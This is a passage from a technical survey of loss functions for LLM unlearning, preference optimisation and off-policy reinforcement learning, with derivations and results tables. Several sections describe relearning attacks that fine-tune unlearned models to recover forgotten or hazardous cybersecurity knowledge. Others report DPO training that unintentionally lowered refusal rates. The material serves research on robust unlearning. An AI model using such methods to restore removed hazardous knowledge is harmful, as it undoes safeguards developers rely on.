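| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The model trained with the KL loss recovered almost as much knowledge as the one trained with GradDiff, so a floor and a target together are not enough to prevent recovery. JensUn resisted recovery on the retain set only after the longer training, which made almost no difference for the other methods. JensUn could be trained for longer because the quality of its general answers held up, unlike that of the other three.

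None of that fine-tuning used forgotten facts. In a harder test, Singh and colleagues gave the attacker two of the five forgotten topics and asked the model 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. In a third test, the model relearned 10 of 20 forgotten questions about the Salem trials and then answered 1 of the other 10 correctly. Quantising the 400-step model to 8 or 4 bits recovered nothing.

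A very persistent tendency to refuse could produce some of these results without any loss of knowledge. JensUn's refusals do spread a little, to 9 per cent of answers on topics close to the Cod Wars and 3.4 per cent across the whole retain set. But training the model to answer ten questions about Salem should have removed a refusal on that subject, and it produced only one more fact afterwards. This is good evidence that the stored knowledge was damaged, although it comes from a single small set of facts.

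These results may look incompatible with the overlap of 0.447 that Yin and colleagues found for the same method because the two groups tested models in very different states. Yin and colleagues' JensUn model on TOFU had barely forgotten anything before relearning began. Its exact memorisation score was 0.945 out of 1, and membership inference could pick out the forget set almost perfectly. JensUn's gradient is tiny at first, when the refusal is still improbable, so a short or gentle run could easily leave the model almost unchanged. Singh and colleagues trained their model on five paraphrases of each question, after which it could produce none or 1 per cent of the facts.

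The other differences between the experiments are smaller and don't all favor the same result. The model learned about TOFU's invented authors through recent fine-tuning, but it learned the historical facts in its original training. The attackers also used different data, and one group counted shared words while the other had a language model judge whether each answer was correct. When Yin and colleagues themselves ran JensUn for five epochs on MUSE's news, overlap rose only from 0.038 to 0.044 after relearning. The results do not really conflict over what JensUn does once something has been fully forgotten, because the TOFU experiment did not test that.

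Other relearning results need the same check. In one setting of *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), an NPO model's scores after relearning were all within 2.3 points of the original model's, but they were already within 2.5 points before relearning. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) found that NPO resisted relearning better when training also favoured weights where nearby weights have a similar loss. Yin and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.414 for that combination against 0.348 for plain NPO, but their combined model had forgotten far less than the plain one.

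### Where in the model the change happens

Xiao, Xu and colleagues offer an explanation for relearning that does not depend on the shape of the loss. They recorded the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the forget set and ranked the directions in which those activations vary by the amount of variation. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Gradient ascent changed the model mainly along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Other unlearning losses showed the same pattern.

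In a simplified model of training, they derive that the fraction of a change that relearning reverses after $T$ steps is about

$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction and $c$ a constant. If $c\sigma^2$ is 0.1 for one direction and 0.001 for another, ten steps reverse 63 per cent of the change along the first and 1 per cent along the second.

Their experiments on hazardous cybersecurity questions use the same kind of loss throughout and vary the direction. The loss, called MLP Breaking, penalises internal outputs that still resemble the original ones and switches off once they no longer do, so it has a floor, a cut-off and a finite minimiser.

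| Training | MMLU (%) | Hazardous questions after unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| Dominant directions removed from the loss | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| Dominant directions removed from the gradients | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| Removed from both | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Although its loss had every property a bounded loss can offer, the plain method retained almost none of its forgetting. Steering the same loss away from the dominant directions preserved most of the forgetting and reduced general knowledge only slightly. The paper's own change to the loss did little by itself, and the larger gain came from an earlier technique that filters the gradients.

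Two other studies examine the model's weights without relearning. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) blended the weights of unlearned and retrained models in varying proportions and checked whether forgetting changed smoothly along the way. Among the methods tested, it did so only for NPO. This favours NPO's gentler updates, although a smooth path does not show that the knowledge has gone. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how far unlearning changed the influence of individual weights on the loss. Even RMU, which has an explicit target, hardly separated hazardous text from related text that the model should have kept. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the change was 7.1 per cent for the hazardous text and 6.0 per cent for the related text.

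*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compared GradDiff, whose loss has no lower bound, with RMU and training towards maximum entropy, whose losses are bounded below. It then trained a new model to copy the outputs of each unlearned model. The copies resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on data without the unwanted material. Whichever loss was used, the copy is unlikely to pick up knowledge that the unlearned model still holds in its weights but no longer shows in its outputs.

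## Learning from chosen and rejected answers

Unlike a forget set, preference data include an example of what the model should write instead. DPO, unlike NPO, trains on this chosen answer as well as on the rejected one. In practice, DPO often makes both answers less likely and shifts their probability to answers that no rater has compared, even though training on the chosen answer should shift probability towards it.

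### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO in 2023 from the RLHF objective, the expected reward $r$ minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. For one prompt, that objective equals a constant minus $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives, with $x$ and $y$ left out for brevity,

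$$r = \beta\,\big(\log Z + \log \pi^* - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the usual reward model's loss, $-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The difference is $\beta m$, where $m$ is the margin defined earlier, and substituting it into the loss gives the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$.

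The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ has magnitude $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. For $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.05 at a margin of 0, where training starts, 0.027 at a margin of 10 and 0.0007 at a margin of 50. The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so if the model can rank every pair as the raters did, the DPO loss is bounded below but has no finite minimiser.

Disagreement among raters would give the loss a finite minimiser. If 80 per cent of them prefer the first answer, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(4)/\beta$, or 13.9 at $\beta = 0.1$. A margin of that size still changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about a million. However, most data sets record only one judgement per pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous.

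The loss can fall without the chosen answer becoming more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, raising the chosen answer to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.37. Leaving it at 0.4 and cutting the rejected answer to 0.001 lowers the loss to 0.01. Raising the chosen answer's probability can add at most 0.92 to the margin here, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but there is no limit to how much lowering the rejected answer's probability can add.

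The imbalance is smaller for real answers. A long chosen answer might have a log-probability of −200, which leaves it plenty of room to rise. So training can reduce the loss by changing only the rejected answer's probability, but it doesn't have to.

### Why a unanimous preference overrides the KL penalty

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a separate problem in the reward behind the loss. If raters prefer one answer with probability $q$, the reward model implies a reward gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ between the two answers. The gap is 1.4 at 80 per cent, 4.6 at 99 per cent and infinite at 100 per cent. No finite penalty can offset an infinite gap, so the best policy never gives the losing answer, however large the developer makes $\beta$.

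Unanimous preferences are common in small samples. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 80 per cent of the time, and three people compare the two. All three will pick the preferred answer about half the time, and the data then imply an infinite gap between the answers' scores. Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

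Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability itself as the reward. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward has a ceiling. Take a prompt with two possible answers, each with a reference probability of one half, where raters always prefer the first. Against an answer drawn from the reference model, the first wins 75 per cent of the time, counting a comparison with itself as an even chance, and the second wins 25 per cent. The reward gap is 0.5. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy gives the loser a probability of $\sigma(-0.5/0.1)$, which is about 0.7 per cent. The same calculation for other preferences gives:

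| Raters who prefer the winner | Reward gap, DPO | Loser's probability, DPO | Reward gap, IPO | Loser's probability, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.39 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.30 | 0.047 |
| 99% | 4.60 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.49 | 0.0074 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0067 |

The bound therefore changes the optimum, regardless of learning rate or stopping time. This difference matters only when the penalty has enough weight. At $\beta = 0.01$, IPO would give the rejected answer a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which is effectively zero.

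To train on pairs directly, IPO uses the squared loss

$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The target comes from using each pair twice, once in the recorded order with a target of $1/\beta$ and once reversed with a target of zero. The best compromise is halfway between. Unlike DPO, this loss has a finite minimiser and pulls the margin back if it overshoots. (Some adversarial training methods have borrowed it for that reason.)

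Azar and colleagues tested both losses on three abstract options, using data that ranked them in a strict order. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top option at every penalty weight they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as the weight rose. They did not test either loss on language models.

### IPO fixes a ratio, not the probabilities

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes IPO for controlling only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so neither has to stay near its probability under the reference model. Azar and colleagues give an example in an appendix, with three answers that are equally likely under the reference model and a data set that compares only the first two. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a unanimous preference, IPO's loss is lowest when the first answer is about 148 times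 as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.662, 0.0045 and 0.333 satisfy this, but so do 0.0148, 0.0001 and 0.985, which put nearly all the probability on the third answer, which nobody rated.

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO optimum is unique, but only if the compared answers include every answer the reference model could generate. Two answers per prompt are a small fraction of these.

Training towards a fixed change in the ratio can also leave the rejected answer ranked higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer exceeds that for the chosen answer by more than the target margin, a model with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −60 for the chosen answer and −50 for the rejected one. At $\beta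 = 0.1$ the target margin is 5, so the IPO loss reaches zero when the gap has shrunk from 10 to 5, and the rejected answer is still about 148 times as likely as the chosen one.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even as the loss falls. This is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good answers, but they call it catastrophic if the probability shifts to much worse ones.

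Earlier work attributed drops in the preferred answer's probability to long answers, large data sets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues found that the probability can drop without any of these. They asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and used DPO to train it on that one prompt for 100 steps to prefer one single-word answer to another. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but this was harmless because other spellings of "yes" became more likely. When OLMo-1B, a smaller model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the words that became more likely included the opposite answer, "Yes".

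In the OLMo-1B runs reported in the appendix, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, which the model treats as a different token from "no" without the space. The reversal of meaning was temporary in these runs, but stopping early would have preserved it.

### How similar answers cause displacement

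In the toy model with three patient names, where training acts directly on the logits, DPO cannot make the chosen answer less likely, because it raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. A real model computes all its logits from a shared vector $h$, which its last hidden layer produces for the context. Each token $z$ has an output vector $W_z$, and its logit is the dot product of $W_z$ and $h$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, the difference between the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens.

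If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what they share cancels in this difference, and what remains can point away from the chosen token. The next table uses invented two-number vectors, and $h$ moves three units along the difference between "No" and "Never".

| Token | Output vector | Change in logit per unit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
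| Never (rejected) | (1.5, 1) | −1.75 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 3.75, as it should under DPO. But "Never" is more strongly negative than "No" in this example, so moving away from it also means moving towards "Yes". In a real model, training also changes the output vectors, which helps raise the chosen token's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that if training changes only the output vectors, a single pair of one-token answers cannot produce displacement.

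For longer answers, they derive a similarity score called CHES from the hidden vectors. With $H_c$ and $H_r$ as the sums of those vectors over the tokens of each answer, it is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2.$$

To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell. In low-scoring groups, that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

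### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

In the same study, Razin and colleagues then tried to train two models that already refused most unsafe requests to refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as better than a compliant answer. If both answers refused or both complied, a separate reward model ranked them. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other.

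After one pass through the data, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data contained no reward for helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, also reduced refusals. The learning rate was the largest that kept the loss falling, and a lower one might have reduced refusals less.

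Their remedy filters the training data and keeps the loss unchanged. They kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose. Adding an ordinary prediction loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Training on human-labelled pairs, each with one refusal and one compliant answer, avoided displacement altogether.

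The filtered set had only about 18 of the 370 pairs. At the published batch size of 32, one pass over it is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full set. Less training may therefore partly explain the missing damage, but it would not explain why refusals went up. A run on 18 randomly chosen pairs would help separate the effect of filtering from the effect of less training.

### Whether a bound on the margin helps

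IPO limits the margin without changing the direction in which the model moves. Any loss that depends only on the margin has a gradient equal to some number times the same direction, which raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one. The shape of the loss affects only the number. For one pair and very small steps, DPO and IPO therefore take the model along the same path, but IPO stops at its target margin while DPO keeps increasing the margin.

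In the example with "No" and "Never", IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ stops at a margin gain of 5, with "No" at 0.13 and "Yes" at 0.87. At $\beta = 1$ it stops at a gain of 0.5, with "No" at 0.83 and "Never" down only from 0.05 to 0.03. The tighter bound avoids most of the displacement because it stops most of the training. With many pairs the comparison is harder, because DPO and IPO weight the pairs differently and their training trajectories diverge.

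Razin and colleagues repeated the single-word experiment with IPO. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" again dropped from 0.88 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" and "Sure", among others, became more probable. The largest drop in the other models was 0.25. These runs used a learning rate ten times lower than the DPO runs and a penalty weight of 0.01, which sets the target margin at 50, a very loose bound. With larger penalty weights, the log-probabilities hardly changed. IPO's finite target therefore does not by itself prevent displacement, and it isn't necessary for doing so, since DPO raises the probability of the chosen answers when the answers are sufficiently distinct.

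### Limiting the credit for lowering the rejected answer

Cho and colleagues bound only the rejected side. Their loss, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability with a mixture of its current and reference values:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\pi(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected answer adds at most $\log 2$ to the margin. Any further progress has to come from the chosen answer. The table returns to the reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, again with $\beta = 1$.

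| Chosen | Rejected | DPO loss | IPO loss | Bounded-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 16.9 | 0.41 |
| 0.04 | 0.0061 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 1.84 |
| 0.04 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 41.1 | 1.79 |

In the last two rows, the chosen answer has lost nine tenths of its probability. One of these rows gets a perfect score under IPO and the other gets a nearly perfect score under DPO, but both score much worse than the starting model under Bounded-DPO.

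This leads to a short guarantee. If the Bounded-DPO loss on a pair is no higher than it was at the start, then

$$\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_{\text{mix}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \;\ge\; 1-\lambda.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the chosen answer can lose at most half its probability, which is trivial for a text of several hundred tokens. The condition rules out severe displacement, but Cho and colleagues prove this only for a single pair whose loss falls at every step. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

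The KL penalty still fails to constrain the policy when the rejected side is bounded. The Bounded-DPO optimum gives the chosen answer a probability of 1 and the rejected answer 0, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the example above, the loss has a floor of 0.18 instead of zero, but it still has no finite minimiser. Azar and colleagues' objection to DPO also applies to Bounded-DPO.

Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. Under Bounded-DPO, the chosen answers became more likely, the rejected ones became less likely, and the model stayed close to its reference. DPOP, which penalises a chosen answer for falling below its reference probability, had similar results. Adding a prediction loss on the chosen answers to DPO also made them more likely, but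 moved the model much further from the reference.

On IFEval, which tests instruction following, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 and DPO scored 25.3 with the small model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they scored 74.3 and 72.7. These modest gains come from single runs, and none of the experiments measured refusals.

### Which divergences can resist displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, keep the structure of DPO and replace the KL penalty. They consider penalties of the form

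$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the case $f(t) = t\log t$. Repeating the DPO derivation gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_c) - \beta f'(t_r)\big),$$

where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. The derivation works only if the best policy gives every answer some probability. Provided that $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ goes to zero, a limit of minus infinity is both necessary and sufficient for this. The function doesn't need to be convex, as earlier work had assumed.

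The condition for resisting displacement concerns the value of $t$ at which $f$ is lowest. The same loss of probability also follows from a defective version of the RLHF problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the data set. Suppose some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as the rated ones, and $f$ is lowest at $c \le 1$. Every optimum of the defective problem then gives each rated answer, chosen or rejected, at most $c$ times its reference probability. For KL, $c$ is $1/e$, so even chosen answers lose at least 63 per cent of their reference probability. To avoid this forced loss, $f$ must be lowest at 1 or above.

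Pipano and colleagues describe the condition as necessary but not proven sufficient. It is necessary for these optima but not for every training run, since Razin and colleagues saw the probability of chosen answers rise under ordinary DPO when the pairs were distinct. Even at $c = 1$, the theorem shows only that chosen answers do not gain probability.

The loss formula also shows why the condition can't be sufficient by itself. If $f'$ goes to minus infinity at zero, lowering $t_r$ enough brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer. Every loss in this family therefore has the weakness that Cho and colleagues found in DPO. Bounded-DPO avoids this by limiting how much the loss can fall when the rejected answer becomes less likely, so it isn't in this family.

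The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at 1. It saturates far sooner than DPO. At a penalty weight of 0.01, cutting the rejected answer's probability to a hundredth of its reference value lowers the SquaredPO loss to 0.01. The DPO loss reaches the same value only at a margin of about 460.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both losses to summarise Reddit posts. Chosen answers still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by less. Under DPO, 99.6 per cent of the chosen answers that fell in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. They also had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those of the original model:

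| Epochs of training | DPO win rate (%) | SquaredPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

After four epochs, SquaredPO is far ahead of DPO. But DPO's best checkpoint, after one epoch, matches the best SquaredPO checkpoint within the margin of error, and neither is much better than the original model. On this task, the new penalty prevented a decline that stopping after one epoch would also have prevented.

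## Punishing bad outputs in reinforcement learning

DPO lowers a rejected answer's probability only relative to that of a chosen answer, but in reinforcement learning an answer can have a negative reward of its own. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, takes an answer $y$ with reward $R$ and moves the parameters in the direction $R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$. If $R$ is −1, this is the same step as gradient ascent on that answer's loss in unlearning.

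The push against a bad answer fades as the answer becomes rare in on-policy training, but not in off-policy training. In on-policy training, the current model writes new answers for every step. If we treat a whole answer as a single token, an answer with probability $p$ makes up a fraction $p$ of the samples, so the average push on its logit is $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ does. Off-policy training reuses stored answers from an older version of the model or from another model. A stored answer stays in the data however unlikely it becomes, so its push stays close to full strength and the loss has no lower bound. Developers accept this because new answers take a lot of time and compute to generate and score. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) notes that some rewards take hours to produce.

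### How an importance weight creates a floor

Suppose an old policy $\mu$ wrote the stored answers. The quantity that training should maximise is the average reward of the current policy $\pi$, and importance sampling rewrites it as an average over the old answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y).$$

For an answer with a reward of −1, the loss is now the ratio $\pi/\mu$, which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is $\frac{\pi}{\mu}\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient ascent step multiplied by the same ratio. For an answer that had a probability of 0.5 under the old policy:

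| Current probability | Push without the weight | Push with the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 |

Importance weighting is close to NPO with $\beta=1$, whose weight on a rare answer is about twice the importance weight. Both weights shrink too soon on long answers. The importance weight can also grow too large. If training on other examples makes each token of a 100-token bad answer 10 per cent more likely, the weight rises to about 14,000, and that answer dominates the batch.

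### PPO's cut-off lasts for one iteration

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, combines the importance weight with a cut-off. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $r$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the old policy, and the advantage $A$ is the reward minus a baseline. The clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. With $A=-1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the loss is simply $\max(r, 0.8)$. Training pushes the token down until it has lost a fifth of its probability, and then the gradient is zero. Nothing pulls the token back up if it overshoots.

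The floor lasts only until the next iteration, when the updated model becomes the new "old" policy and writes new answers. A token that loses a fifth of its probability in each of 50 iterations ends up about 70,000 times less likely than at the start. Over a whole run, sampling limits the punishment more than the clip does, because a token is punished only when it appears in a sampled answer. With eight answers per prompt, a token with a probability of 0.001 appears about once in every 125 times the prompt is used.

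Even within an iteration, the clip only loosely limits how far a whole answer's probability can fall, because it applies to each token separately. A 100-token answer can become five billion times less likely before the clip blocks any of its tokens. The clip also doesn't limit the weight of a punished token that becomes more likely. If the token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, its weight is 10.

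### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, designed a method (TOPR) for training much longer on the same stored answers. It caps the importance weight on bad answers at 1 and leaves good answers unweighted:

$$\nabla J = \sum_{R\ge 0}\mu R\,\nabla\log\pi \;+\; \sum_{R<0}\mu\,\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu},\,1\Big)R\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

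A weight on good answers would slow learning exactly where the model needs it most, on good answers that it rarely gives.

Le Roux and colleagues also consider a minimum weight $a$ on bad answers, and prove that the objective is bounded when $a$ is zero and unbounded for any $a$ above zero. Below a ratio of $a$, the weight stops shrinking and training becomes gradient ascent at a fraction of its usual speed. With $a=0.1$, the loss on one bad answer falls from 0.1 at a ratio of 0.1 to −0.13 at 0.01 and −1.05 at one in a million. They conclude that any minimum weight "must eventually lead to model degeneracy".

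That conclusion goes further than the proof, because an unbounded objective can still lead to a sensible policy. Arnal and colleagues show this for REINFORCE without importance weights, using a policy that has a separate logit for every answer. The baseline $V$ affects only the noise in the updates in on-policy training, but it changes where training ends when the answers were stored from an older policy. If $V$ is below the old policy's average reward, training converges to a policy at least as good as the old one. If $V$ is at or above that average, training usually converges to a single answer.

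For example, suppose the old policy gives correct answer A half the time, correct answer B 30 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. Correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Their formula gives these final probabilities:

| Baseline $V$ | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
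| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer disappears in every row, although only the loss in the top row has a lower bound. The rows differ in how varied the correct answers are. In a language model, all answers share parameters, so a loss with no lower bound can damage everything else as it keeps pushing against the wrong answer.

In this idealised setting, TOPR ends in the top row, as would training on correct answers alone. So if bad answers help TOPR, they must do so through what answers share inside a real model. The top row is optimal only because each answer is rewarded as simply right or wrong. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, without a KL penalty, such updates leave the best policy unchanged only if the weights at that policy are proportional to the full importance ratio. TOPR can violate this condition when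 rewards are graded. For example, given two equally common answers with rewards of 1 and 2, it converges to giving the better one only two thirds of the time.

### What happened on stored maths solutions

Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They then trained the model on these solutions in a single pass, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the scoring program needed. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. They used no early stopping, so plain REINFORCE's final score is lower than it would have been if training had stopped before the collapse.

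Training on only the correct solutions was also stable, but it produced a clearly less accurate model than TOPR did. TOPR's extra gains came from problems the model had rarely or never solved. TOPR worked best when correct solutions had only about 10 to 20 per cent of the total weight.

Arnal and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, a low baseline that emphasises good answers. The two recommendations are compatible, because their method has no importance weight to make heavy punishment safe. A low baseline is not a clear win either. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, a 2026 paper, it averaged 48.4 per cent over seven maths benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO, but did worse on the three sets taken from the AMC and AIME competitions. (GRPO is a variant of PPO whose baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt.)

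Le Roux and colleagues also tested the floor without the cap on the weight, using ordinary importance sampling. It performed as well as TOPR under the default settings. Its gradients kept growing, but gradient clipping hid the problem. When they loosened the clipping and made 60 per cent of the data negative, ordinary importance sampling left the model worse than before training, while TOPR still improved it.

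### Whether punishment narrows the range of answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own new answers to competition maths problems, using only the correct answers or only the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second percentage depends on how varied the model's answers are.

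| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Punishing wrong answers alone raised accuracy on MATH almost as much as PPO did, and it preserved the variety that training on correct answers reduced. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a gradient of $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as a wrong token becomes rare. But their training loss also divides by the old probability, so a newly sampled token gets a push of about $1-p$, and the shrinking comes from sampling the token less often. Performance still declined after hundreds of steps of punishment alone. Adding the correct answers with a small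 weight prevented this decline.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) seem to find the reverse in *BAPO*. In GRPO training on stale answers, punished tokens outnumbered rewarded ones and contributed more of the loss, partly because the model writes longer answers to problems it fails. When they lowered PPO's cut-off to allow more punishment of unlikely tokens, accuracy dropped and entropy collapsed faster.

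The toy model with three patient names reconciles these results. A step against "Anna", the likeliest name, raises the entropy from 0.83 to 0.95, while a step against "John", the least likely, lowers it to 0.59. New samples consist mostly of likely tokens, so punishing them tends to raise entropy. Stale samples include more tokens that have since become unlikely, and punishing those concentrates probability on the tokens that are already most likely.

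BAPO adjusts both clipping limits at every step until rewarded tokens supply at least 40 per cent of the loss, or the limits reach the end of their allowed range. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with BAPO scored 70.8 per cent on AIME 2024 and 62.5 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 69.2 and 59.2 per cent with GRPO. Each exam has 30 problems, so the gains are about half a problem and one problem. BAPO also raises the upper limit, so these results do not isolate the effect of limiting punishment. *ASymPO* (2026) traces instability to a related imbalance, in which rewarded and punished answers stop cancelling out because their log-probabilities differ in scale.

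### Score centring

Some instability is unrelated to the objective lacking a lower bound. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a number puzzle. When the model trained on stored answers, training was stable only without negative rewards. They then had a slightly altered copy of the model write new answers throughout training, to imitate the numerical differences between the programs that generate text and those that train the model. In this setup, training without negative rewards was the least stable, and training with a mixture of positive and negative rewards was the most stable.

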